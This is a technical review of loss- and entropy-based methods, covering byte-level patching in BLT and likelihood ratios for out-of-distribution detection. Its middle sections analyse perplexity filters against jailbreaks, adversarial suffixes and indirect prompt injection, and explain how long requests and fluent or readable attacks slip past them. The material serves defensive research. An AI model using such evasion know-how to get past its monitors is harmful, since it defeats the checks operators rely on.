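Repetition was already a problem in the original paper. When a phrase recurs, the patcher can predict it from the earlier copy, so entropy falls and patches get longer. In one multiple-choice question, a phrase that appeared in all four answer options was split into many patches the first time and very few the next three times. Pagnoni and colleagues considered this efficient but thought it might hurt reasoning. For their largest training run, they cleared the patcher's context at every new line and started a patch wherever entropy rose by more than a threshold from one byte to the next, H(x_t) − H(x_{t−1}) > θ_r. When testing that model, they also lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved its results but required more runs of the large model. According to Vera Zúñiga, the final version of the paper uses the fixed threshold unless it states otherwise,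 and so does BLT-1B, the 1-billion-parameter model that Meta released.

*Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) separates the extra computation from the patches. Inside a long patch, the decoder works from an increasingly outdated vector, a problem the paper calls patch lag. The system runs the large network on the unfinished patch whenever entropy passes a threshold, then discards the result once the patch is complete. With fixed patches of 16 bytes, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 48.0% to 54.2%, about the same as a model that runs its large network at every byte.

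*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), Meta's successor to the original model, keeps the entropy patcher but changes how the model generates text. In one variant, the small decoder continues past the point where entropy would have stopped it and drafts 8 or 16 bytes. The full model then checks the draft and keeps the bytes before the first one it would have predicted differently. This cut estimated memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss in task performance. The full model also divides the draft into patches by entropy, so the check cannot correct errors caused by where the patches start.

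### The blind spot at computed results

Suppose a worked solution contains "16 - 3 - 4 =". The next byte is almost certainly a digit, but a model has to do the subtraction to know which one. If the next byte is certain to be a digit, its entropy is at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which it reaches when all ten digits are equally likely. The start of a new word can have higher entropy because many more bytes are possible.

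The ceiling matters when the patch budget is small. For BLT-1B to start patches at only 10% of bytes, Vera Zúñiga had to set the threshold at about 3.36 bits, just above the ceiling. The entropy rule then doesn't start patches at most computed results. The patcher's median entropy at these positions is 2.8 to 3.0 bits, which is below the threshold but much higher than the near-zero entropy of a confident error.

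Vera Zúñiga's follow-up preprint, *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026), reports next-byte entropy across 1,292 solutions. Entropy averaged 2.90 bits at the start of a computed result and 1.11 bits over all bytes. Computed results ranked at the 85.5th percentile on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.85, but only 18.4% of them passed the threshold for a 10% budget. A system that can act on only the highest-entropy tenth of bytes would therefore miss most computed results, even though entropy ranks them well.

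To measure the damage, Vera Zúñiga used 294 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with worked solutions. The 294 problems contain 796 computed results. BLT-1B received the true text up to each result, and the result counted as correct only if every byte was the model's top prediction. The experiment changed where patches start but not the model's weights.

| Where patches start | Share of bytes | Computed results that start a patch | Computed results right | Final answers right |
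|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT-1B's default | 25.5% | 79% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
| Entropy | 10.6% | 16% | 19.0% | 51.4% |
| After each "=", then by entropy | 10.6% | 100% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Boundary dependence alone | 10.0% | 100% | 67.8% | 4.8% |
| Entropy plus boundary dependence | 10.5% | 100% | 67.1% | 62.9% |

Placing a boundary after each "=" raised accuracy on computed results by 32.8 points with the same number of patches. The model could often do the arithmetic, but only if its large network ran at that point.

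A model might learn to work within a small budget, so Vera Zúñiga also trained small sets of added weights for BLT-1B under each 10% layout. Accuracy on computed results rose to 32.9% with entropy and 72.7% with entropy plus boundary dependence, still a gap of about 40 points.

The ceiling explains much of the pattern. After "=", the patcher gave digits a median probability of 0.966, and 18.9% of the values started a patch. Where a dollar sign followed the "=", the median was 0.996 and none of the values started a patch. Replacing "=" with "is" lowered the median to 0.736, because "is" can introduce many things besides a number. After this change, 65.7% of the same values started a patch. The replacement also adds a byte before each value, so it doesn't isolate the cue perfectly.

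Entropy misses fewer computed values as the budget grows. On 915 further problems, it started a patch at 14% of these values with a 10% budget, 56% with 15%, 89% with 20% and 97% with 25%. BLT-1B is therefore largely unaffected at its default setting. But the original paper's scaling experiments used average patches of 6 and 8 bytes, and at 8 bytes BLT-1B would start a patch at only 28% of the values.

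### Turning measured loss into a lookup table

Placing a boundary after every "=" works only because someone knows how the solutions are written. Ranking positions by true loss would not generally be a good substitute, because part of the loss is irreducible. In the follow-up, Vera Zúñiga inserted random four-digit ticket numbers into the problems. Starting a patch at a computed result reduced the loss on it by 3.13 bits, but starting one at a random number increased the loss by 0.72 bits. Both can have an entropy near 3.32 bits per digit, but the large model can remove much of the uncertainty about the computed result and none of it for the random number.

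Boundary dependence measures how much the large model helps. The procedure for BLT-1B has a stage on stored text and a stage at run time:

1. Take 400 GSM8K training problems and run the model over them with its default patches, recording the loss on every true byte.
2. Run it again with entropy patches at a 10% budget and record the losses again.
3. For each position, calculate the average rise in loss over that byte and the next three.
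4. Group the positions by the two bytes that precede them, and store the average rise for each pair in a table.
5. At run time, look up the last two bytes and start a patch if the stored value passes a threshold.

The average rise was 1.27 bits (0.88 nats) after "=", compared with 0.19 bits over all positions. The pairs with the highest values included "=" followed by a dollar sign, a zero followed by a multiplication sign, and "5=". The combined rule puts the entropy and the table value on a common scale and adds them.

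Only the first two steps use the true next bytes. The resulting rule reads two bytes that have already arrived, so it can be used at run time. Gollakota and colleagues' loss predictors also learn from true labels and then run without them, but they estimate the loss itself. Boundary dependence estimates how much the loss would rise without enough runs of the large model, which is closer to what BLT needs. The boundary-dependence table also marked positions before operands and operators, which may be why the combined rule did better than a boundary after each "=".

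### What the table costs and where it fails

The lookup takes almost no computation. Vera Zúñiga estimates that BLT-1B's encoder and decoder need 299 million operations per byte, the patcher 199 million per byte, and the large model 2,653 million per patch. An entropy rule with a 10% budget takes 65% of the default computation. Using the table alone takes 48%, because it replaces the patcher. The combined rule still needs the patcher, so it saves no more computation than the entropy rule.

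Entropy starts a patch at nearly all of the final answers, however, while the table alone misses them because they follow the words "The final answer is", which look nothing like arithmetic. Without entropy, accuracy on the final answers drops to 4.8%.

Building the table requires stored text in the right format, two passes of the model over that text, and a model that has learned to use patches at the relevant positions. The method failed with small models trained on entropy patches, because their training data rarely had a patch at a computed result and removing one there made little difference. Vera Zúñiga had to train a reference model with patches at random positions and measure how much adding a patch reduced the loss.

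A table also fails when the format changes. The GSM8K table started no patches at the values in program traces, which are step-by-step records of a program's variables. A table fitted to a corpus of mostly web pages missed every computed result in the math solutions. Two bytes can identify a familiar cue such as "=", but they don't show that a value has to be computed when ordinary words introduce it, and the lookup provides no sign of the failure.

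The evidence that boundary dependence helps is narrow. All the accuracies come from tests that supply the true preceding text. When BLT-1B generates whole solutions, it gets only about 2% of GSM8K answers right, even after the added training. Final answers are a weak test of reasoning here, since 94.6% of them repeat the last number in the solution. In 54-million-parameter models trained from scratch, accuracy on computed results was 35.9% with boundary dependence and 13.9% with entropy. With a slightly different training recipe, the figures were 35.1% and 20.7%, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

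Both preprints have a single author, who ran the experiments with an AI coding agent. Their second versions correct or withdraw several earlier claims, including the claim that Scratchpad Patching's entropy trigger has the same blind spot. In a test on very small models, that trigger did no better than random positions on final answers (5.6% against 5.9%), but scores on computed results stayed near zero under every trigger, so the test was inconclusive.

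Outside worked arithmetic, other rules rarely did better than entropy. The follow-up tested several on BLT-1B in six domains, including Python code, Wikipedia and clinical cases. None predicted whole words and numbers more accurately than entropy in more than one domain.

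## Perplexity filters on prompts already received

BLT uses entropy because the next byte does not exist yet. A prompt filter can use the true loss instead because it scores only text already received, including any emails or web pages the system adds to the prompt.

If the provider hides the main model's probabilities, an operator can first run the prompt through a small separate model, though this requires an extra pass. Most researchers study these filters as a way to catch attacks, so they test the filters on a narrow range of out-of-distribution text.

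### The first test with GPT-2

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compares GPT-2's perplexity on three sets of prompts: 1,407 with machine-generated adversarial suffixes, 79 human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to persuade a model to do what it would otherwise refuse), and about 175,000 ordinary prompts.

Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, except those that still had a placeholder for a suffix. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks, so a threshold alone would have raised many false alarms.

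Alon and Kamfonas trained a set of decision trees to detect attacks from a prompt's perplexity and number of tokens. This classifier had an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the share of attacks caught.

On the test set, the classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. The paper's table shows that it caught 355 machine-generated attacks and missed 4, which contradicts the paper's statement that all the misses were human-written. The paper shows false alarms on ordinary prompts only in a plot, but the F2 scores imply fewer than 20 among roughly 26,000 prompts.

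Length helped because a suffix follows a complete request, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were only a few words long. One-word chat messages such as "yes" and "continue" had no perplexity because GPT-2 had no earlier text from which to predict them.

### How a long request hides a suffix

The perplexity of a whole prompt depends on the average loss per token, so a long, ordinary request can hide a very strange suffix. If n request tokens have a perplexity of 10 and 28 suffix tokens have a perplexity of 25,000, then

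log PPL = (n · log 10 + 28 · log 25,000) / (n + 28).

These perplexities come from a simple model in *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*. The average loss is 3.32 bits on the request and 14.61 bits on the suffix.

| Request tokens | Average loss over the prompt | Perplexity of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.85 bits | about 1,840 |
| 500 | 3.92 bits | about 15 |

When the request is 500 tokens long, the suffix raises the prompt's perplexity only from 10 to 15, which is lower than that of many ordinary questions. A threshold of 1,000 already misses the suffix when the request reaches 20 tokens.

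In the model, the request does not affect the suffix's probabilities, which the blog post calls a big assumption. Even so, the model closely matched how perplexity varied with length in real attack prompts of up to about 60 tokens. In a larger collection, prompts with and without a suffix became hard to tell apart as they approached 1,000 tokens. A classifier trained on short attacks, like Alon and Kamfonas's, may therefore fail on longer ones.

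One remedy is to average the loss over short windows and use the highest average. A ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 25,000 however long the request is. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that windows of ten tokens worked best on average across suffixes of different lengths. Their filters caught suffixes of five or ten tokens less often than suffixes of twenty.

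Using windows also makes false alarms more likely, because one odd phrase in a long, ordinary document is enough to trigger the filter. For this work, Alon and Kamfonas cite an average false-alarm rate of about 7% on a set of ordinary instructions.

### Readable attacks and unusual but harmless text

Human-written jailbreaks pass perplexity filters because they are ordinary prose. In the blog post's replication, most had GPT-2 perplexities between 20 and 60, close to the range for ordinary questions. Perplexity does not measure whether a request is harmful. The filters that Jain and colleagues tested also let through every harmful request that had no suffix.

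The same limit applies to instructions hidden in retrieved documents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, tested a perplexity filter on emails containing such instructions. The filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against attacks a person could read.

Harmless text can have a very high perplexity, especially if it is short. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The single typo in the last example puts it above a threshold of 1,000.

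Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores on short prompts containing code, mathematical expressions, irregular symbols, misspellings or words in other languages. The choice of GPT-2 to compute the scores is partly responsible. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, describes GPT-2's probabilities as weaker and less stable outside English. A filter built on GPT-2 would therefore tend to flag harmless prompts from people who write in other languages.

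### Finding where the strange text begins

Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label individual tokens instead of scoring the whole prompt. They compare the language model's probability for each token with its probability under a uniform random draw. Because adversarial tokens tend to sit next to each other, the method also discourages frequent changes of label. In its basic form, it chooses labels c_i, 0 for ordinary and 1 for adversarial, that minimise

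Σ [(1 − c_i) · s_i + c_i · u] + λ · Σ |c_i − c_{i−1}|

where s_i is the token's surprisal under the language model, u is its surprisal under the random draw, and λ is the penalty for each change of label.

Suppose u is 13.3 bits, as for 10,000 equally likely tokens, and λ is 5 bits. Labelling a single typo with a surprisal of 16 bits as adversarial would reduce the total by 2.7 bits but add a penalty of 10 bits for two label changes, so the typo keeps its ordinary label. Labelling a 28-token suffix at 14.6 bits per token as adversarial would reduce the total by about 37 bits and add a penalty of only 5 bits for one label change, regardless of the length of the request before it.

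The blog post reproduces an example in which the method correctly separates a request from its suffix, although both contain surprising and unsurprising tokens. But the method can miss a fluent suffix, because tokens with a surprisal below u are not evidence for changing the label.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for smaller changes that persist. They keep a running sum,

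W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t),

and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Z_t is the entropy at token t minus the median entropy over the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions, divided by a measure of the spread there. An isolated high value soon fades from the sum, while a long run of moderately high values accumulates.

The test used 1,012 attack prompts, many with fluent suffixes, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. Across six models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51. The choice of prompts guaranteed this result, so it does not show how perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filters reached 0.77 to 0.91, and the running sum of entropy reached 0.82 to 0.91.

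Surprisal, the loss on the true token, did better than entropy in the same running sum. On LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.918 with surprisal and 0.878 with entropy. Scoring single tokens instead gave 0.783 and 0.706, so most of the improvement came from adding up evidence over many tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still preferred entropy because they could set its baseline from the system prompt.

Entropy may also depend heavily on the model and the type of suffix. In the blog post's GPT-2 plots, entropy was about the same for requests and suffixes, but the running sum works only if entropy rises when the suffix begins.

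False alarms remain a problem. At the threshold that gave the best results on LLaMA-2-7B, about 20% of the prompts the filter flagged were harmless. Half the test set was attacks, which implies that the filter flagged roughly one harmless prompt in five. Such a filter is more useful for deciding which prompts a slower safety classifier should check. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, using the running sum this way could avoid 42% of the calls to one such classifier without making detection worse overall.

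### Allowing for contexts with many possible continuations

A token can have a low probability because many continuations are plausible or because it is odd in context. Hundreds of place names could follow "I was born in", so each has a low probability, whereas almost any word would be odd after "I was born in New York" except the few that are expected there. Several scores are designed to separate these cases by comparing the true token with the model's other candidates.

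The blog post subtracts entropy from surprisal and calls the result "surprise-surprise":

S₂ = (s − H) / log |V|

where s is the token's surprisal, H is the entropy of the model's prediction and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so log |V| is 15.6 bits. A token with a surprisal of 10 bits scores 0.51 if the entropy was 2 bits and 0 if it was 10 bits.

The score averages zero on text the model samples at temperature 1, because expected surprisal then equals entropy. In the post's plots, the score was about −0.2 on requests and 0.5 on suffixes, a wider gap than with surprisal alone. The post does not test the score as a detector and gives no threshold or error rates.

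Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, use a different correction. For a true token with probability p_i, they add up how far each more likely token exceeds it:

ξ(p_i) = Σ_j max(0, p_j − p_i).

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the unlikely one scores 0.98. If a hundred tokens each have a probability of 0.01, they all score 0. A token with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 6.64 bits in both cases.

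Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on finding grammatical errors in language learners' texts. They used the F0.5 score, which puts more weight on correct alarms than on finding every error. With the Mistral 7B model, oddballness beat raw probability on all six datasets, for example by 46.6 to 41.9 in Czech. Its best threshold also varied less across datasets, from 0.79 to 0.95, compared with 0.00006 to 0.003 for probability. On a standard English dataset, however, the best oddballness score was 43.2, far below the 72.9 of a model trained for the task. These experiments do not show how well oddballness would detect attacks or unfamiliar topics.

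*DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the information in the model's prediction. For each token in the text, the method arranges the possible tokens from most to least likely along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then picks a random point within the true token's stretch. If the text was sampled from the same model at temperature 1, these points are spread evenly over the line. Too many points near 1 mean the text contains more unlikely tokens than the model predicted.

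Here is how the scores compare when the model considers only three tokens. Surprisal minus entropy is in bits, before division by log |V|.

| Probability of the true token | Surprisal | Surprisal minus entropy | Oddballness | Stretch in DMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.51 | −0.56 | 0 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 3.25 | 0.85 | 0.95 to 1 |

Kempton and colleagues used DMAP to check how machine-written texts had been produced. They found that several well-known detection studies had accidentally restricted sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. When they removed the restriction, the AUROC of one popular detector on news-style text from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.702 to 0.200.

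The DMAP paper does not test the method as a prompt filter, and an even spread would be the wrong baseline for one. Under the small model used in the paper, human text had more fairly unlikely tokens and fewer of the most unlikely ones than an even spread would have. A filter would first need to be fitted to the usual pattern for ordinary prompts. The paper's plots also combine about 300 texts of 300 tokens each, whereas a short suffix provides only a few dozen points.

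All these corrections can make a monitor miss high-loss inputs. When a model correctly assigns equal probability to every possible byte in uniformly random data, surprisal minus entropy and oddballness are both zero, although the loss is 8 bits per byte. Comparing the model's likelihood with a second model's is another way to discount text that is inherently hard to predict.

### Loss on web requests

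Average loss can work well when ordinary inputs all follow a similar format. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026), in *X-WAD*, trained two language models on normal requests to a web server and used them to detect attacks. They flagged a request if its average loss exceeded

τ = μ + kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on normal validation requests. They set k to 0.5. X-WAD also colours each token by its probability, so an analyst can see which part of the request raised the score.

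One of the models, SmolLM2, processes text from left to right and needs a single pass. The other, ModernBERT, predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides, which is possible only because the whole request has arrived. It needs five passes, with a different fifth of the tokens hidden each time.

At first, ModernBERT missed 24% of attacks and SmolLM2 missed 15%. The colouring showed that both models gave high probability to some obvious attack strings. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin found the same strings in training requests labelled as normal, and estimated that about 13.8% of the dataset was mislabelled. The models had low loss on these attacks because they had been trained on them.

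After relabelling and retraining, the models missed 3% and 2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 1.1% of normal requests. These figures cannot be cleanly compared with the earlier ones because the relabelling also changed the test set. The researchers based the new labels on attack patterns found among the models' misses and checked only some of the changes by hand.

### Entropy trends inside the model

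Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, use entropy from the middle of the network instead of true-token loss. They apply the model's final output step to the hidden states of an earlier layer, which gives a provisional next-token prediction at each position in the prompt. They then measure how often the entropy of these predictions moves in a given direction from one token to the next.

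Harmful prompts were associated with lower scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and higher scores in Gemma 7B. At a layer about 69% of the way through each network, the average AUROC was 0.941 for Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. The middle layers were not always much better than the output, since Qwen's final layer reached 0.929.

These results come from comparing harmful requests with two sets of harmless prompts. When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, meaning that the harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The signal therefore seems to depend on how a prompt is written rather than on whether it is harmful. The researchers also did not compare the signal with perplexity or prompt length, so a simpler feature might explain part of the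 original result.

### Why these scores do not predict the loss on the answer

A prompt filter measures the model's loss on the prompt, which can differ widely from its loss on the text that should come next. The model may predict the words of "Who was the mayor of this village in 1931?" well but predict the answer poorly. The misspellings in "Waht is teh captial of Frnace?" raise the loss on the prompt, even though the answer is easy to predict.

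Perplexity filters that subtract entropy or mark strange tokens still take all their true tokens from the prompt. The entropy trends do not use true tokens, but Nikolenko and colleagues tested only whether they could separate sets of prompts. Once the system has written an answer, a monitor can compute the perplexity of that output, but there is still no true answer to compare it with.

Unusual prompts may still lead to more errors in a particular product. To find out, an operator would have to grade the answers to past prompts and check whether errors become more common as prompt loss rises. If they do, the operator could use prompt loss to help estimate the risk for new prompts, but would have to measure the relationship again when the model or the users changed.

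## Comparing a fine-tuned model's likelihood with its base model's

Some out-of-distribution inputs are so easy to predict that they have lower loss than the training data. Subtracting a second model's loss can correct for this. Anyone who has fine-tuned a language model already has the base model, which could serve as the second model.

### The likelihood paradox

The likelihood of an input is the probability a model assigns to the entire input. For text, this is the product of the token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the total loss. The obvious detector flags inputs with low likelihood.

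Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this detector can rank inputs in the wrong order, because a model can have a lower loss on unfamiliar kinds of images than on the kind it was trained on. They trained Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its loss averaged 3.46 bits per dimension (one colour value of one pixel) on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 bits on photographs of house numbers, which it was not trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing had a loss of 2.96 bits on clothing and 1.83 bits on handwritten digits.

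Two other kinds of image model behaved the same way, including PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood.

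Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the pattern to the images' simplicity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its compressed file size was below −0.9. When they made random noise coarser in steps, until each image was one flat colour, the likelihood kept rising.

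Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with the same identity that splits next-token loss into two parts. If inputs come from a source Q and the model's distribution is P, then

expected loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

Foreign inputs raise the second term, but if their source is simple, the first term is low, and the total can be below the loss on the training data even if the model is perfect. The argument covers discrete data, so it also explains Arora and colleagues' finding that language models give repetitive text a high probability. After the first copy of a line, both terms are small for the later copies, however foreign the line is.

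Text length is a second problem, because each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1. A 10-token sentence at 6 bits per token has a total loss of 60 bits, while a 300-token document at 3 bits per token has a total loss of 900 bits. Averaging the loss over tokens removes the effect of length but leaves the entropy term.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain the paradox differently in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They argue that ordinary inputs need not lie where likelihood is highest. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. They therefore test whether likelihoods are close to their usual values, which also catches inputs with unusually high likelihood. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out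 that an out-of-distribution input can have an ordinary likelihood if its low entropy happens to offset its high divergence. They also accept that poor model fit may be part of the cause of the paradox.

### The ratio as a test between two sources

Suppose a text x came either from the target distribution p_in, such as legal documents, or from some other distribution p_out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, setting a threshold on p_in(x)/p_out(x) detects at least as many texts from p_out as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. But p_out is unknown. Using raw likelihood amounts to assuming that p_out gives every text the same probability, which poorly describes the texts people send.

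Zhang and colleagues replace p_in with the fine-tuned model and p_out with the base model, on the grounds that the base model has learned from a very broad range of human language. In logarithms, the score is

r(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x).

A high value means the text fits the target domain. The paper uses the inverse ratio, which is higher for text from outside that domain but ranks inputs by fit the same way.

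The base model has usually seen some legal documents too, so it represents all text rather than all other text. In the ideal case this does not matter. If a share π of the base distribution is target text and the rest comes from p_else, then

p_base(x)/p_in(x) = π + (1 − π) · p_else(x)/p_in(x).

The right side rises and falls with p_else/p_in, so both ratios put texts in the same order.

The ratio also removes the entropy term. Averaged over texts from a source Q, it equals

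KL(Q‖P_base) − KL(Q‖P_fine-tuned),

because H(Q) appears in both losses and cancels. The score therefore depends on how much closer fine-tuning has brought the model to Q, and not on how hard Q is to predict.

Here is an invented example, in bits per token, with a model fine-tuned on contracts.

| Text | Entropy of its source | Loss, fine-tuned model | Loss, base model | r per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
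| Dense contract clause | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Nursery rhyme | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The fine-tuned model's loss alone makes the rhyme look more familiar than the clause. The likelihood ratio between the two models orders them correctly, because fine-tuning made the clause easier to predict and the rhyme slightly harder.

### Choosing the background distribution

Earlier researchers had to build their own reference model. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) treated an input as background plus meaningful content. In text, the background would be common words such as "the". They trained a second model on copies of the training data with some values randomly replaced, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the content but preserves the background, which then cancels in the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. Using this ratio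 instead of the likelihood alone raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for detecting images of digits with models trained on images of clothing. For detecting DNA from unfamiliar classes of bacteria, the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, using requests to a digital assistant. They trained a small recurrent network on requests with some words replaced by random ones. They tried drawing the replacements uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, and in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

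Serrà and colleagues used an image compressor as the general model instead of a second network, subtracting each image's compressed size in bits from its loss. With Glow, the AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble those in CIFAR-10, a PixelCNN variant improved only from 0.526 to 0.535. They suggested using text compressors in the same way but tested only images.

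A reference model has to predict foreign inputs reasonably well. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state the condition as, roughly, KL(Q‖R) ≤ KL(P‖R), where R is the reference, Q the foreign source and P the target. If the reference predicts a foreign text as badly as the fine-tuned model does, the two large losses cancel and the text no longer stands out. The relative Mahalanobis distance makes a similar background correction using a model's hidden states.

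### Results on far and near shifts

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, using only text from the target domain. For far shifts, where both the subject and the type of text change, the target was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. With short movie-review sentences as the foreign text, the 7-billion-parameter Llama's raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning it was almost always higher for a review sentence than for a newsgroup post. The ratio of the fine-tuned model's likelihood to the base model's had an AUROC of 1.000, both here and on the other foreign datasets. Mistral's ratio scored at least 0.995.

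This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the newsgroup posts were much longer than most of the foreign texts. That difference by itself explains why raw likelihood did so badly, and it can also help the ratio. If fine-tuning gains 1 bit per token on target text, a 300-token post scores 300 bits but a 10-token sentence from the same domain scores only 10, so a threshold between them would flag the sentence as foreign. Length cannot explain all of the ratio's advantage, because the ratio also scored 1.000 on full-length film reviews, where raw likelihood scored 0.755.

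*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) did about as well with less computation by measuring distances between a pretrained model's embeddings, without fine-tuning. Its AUROC was 1.000 on most of the same far shifts and 0.990 on the film reviews.

Near shifts are a better test because the foreign inputs are also short requests to an assistant, but for things it was not built to handle. Requests in two of the three datasets, ROSTD and SNIPS, average about seven words. For ROSTD, Gangal and colleagues had people write about 4,600 sensible requests outside the assistant's domains. In SNIPS, Zhang and colleagues held out requests about weather and restaurant bookings. The table gives the AUROCs, with Llama 2 7B in the first two columns of results.

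| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Ratio to the base model | Ratio of Gangal and colleagues | Detector that uses class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.982 |

The ratio to the base model beat the older ratio on all three datasets, but it also used far larger models, so the choice of background model may not fully explain the improvement. An earlier comparison using GPT-2 had found the base-model ratio inferior to another method that used no labels. On CLINC150, which has 150 classes of in-distribution requests, a detector that used the class labels did much better than the ratio. At a threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-distribution requests, the ratio wrongly flagged 38% of the in-distribution ones, and the label-based detector wrongly flagged 9%.

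The ratio can do worse than raw likelihood when the base model represents the out-of-distribution text poorly, as it can with spam. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio detected spam much better than raw likelihood in the Enron emails (AUROC 0.991 against 0.721) but worse in text messages (0.866 against 0.960). Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse result to deliberate misspellings, which are unlike the ordinary language the base model represents. If both models have a loss of 9 bits per token on a misspelled message, the log ratio is zero, even though the high loss alone would have flagged the message. Using a base model fine-tuned on spam as the reference raised the AUROC on text messages to 1.000, but this requires examples of the kind of spam to be detected.

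### Scoring the question, the answer or both

A question to a specialised model may be too short to identify its domain. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model write an answer, rather than using a reference answer, and compared four likelihood ratios: for the question alone, for the answer without the question, for the two together, and for the answer given the question.

They tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, and two similar models for law and medicine. The familiar questions came from each model's field. The table shows the AUROCs with foreign questions from BoolQ, a set of general yes/no questions.

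| Model (7 billion parameters) | Question alone | Answer alone | Both together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, on competition problems | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Law | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Medicine | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

Across 18 combinations of model and datasets, the ratio computed on the answer alone had the highest AUROC only in the three that used the law model, and it once fell to 0.496. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the answer alone consistently works best and always scores above 0.5. It was still the safest choice, since each of the other ratios fell to about 0.2 or lower in at least one combination.

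Short questions would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.130. An AUROC that low means fine-tuning usually raised the likelihood of foreign questions more than it did for mathematical ones, or lowered it less. An operator who assumed that a high ratio meant a familiar question would have rejected mostly familiar questions.

Because the fine-tuned model samples the answer, the average of log p_fine-tuned(a|q) − log p_base(a|q) is the divergence KL(p_fine-tuned‖p_base), which measures how much fine-tuning changed the answers to that question. Fine-tuning can also change answers to out-of-distribution questions. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them.

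### What an operator needs

The method requires probabilities from both models for every token. For a prompt, this adds a forward pass through a base model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues did most of their fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator can then keep one copy of the large model in memory and switch off the added weights for the second pass, which saves memory but not computation.

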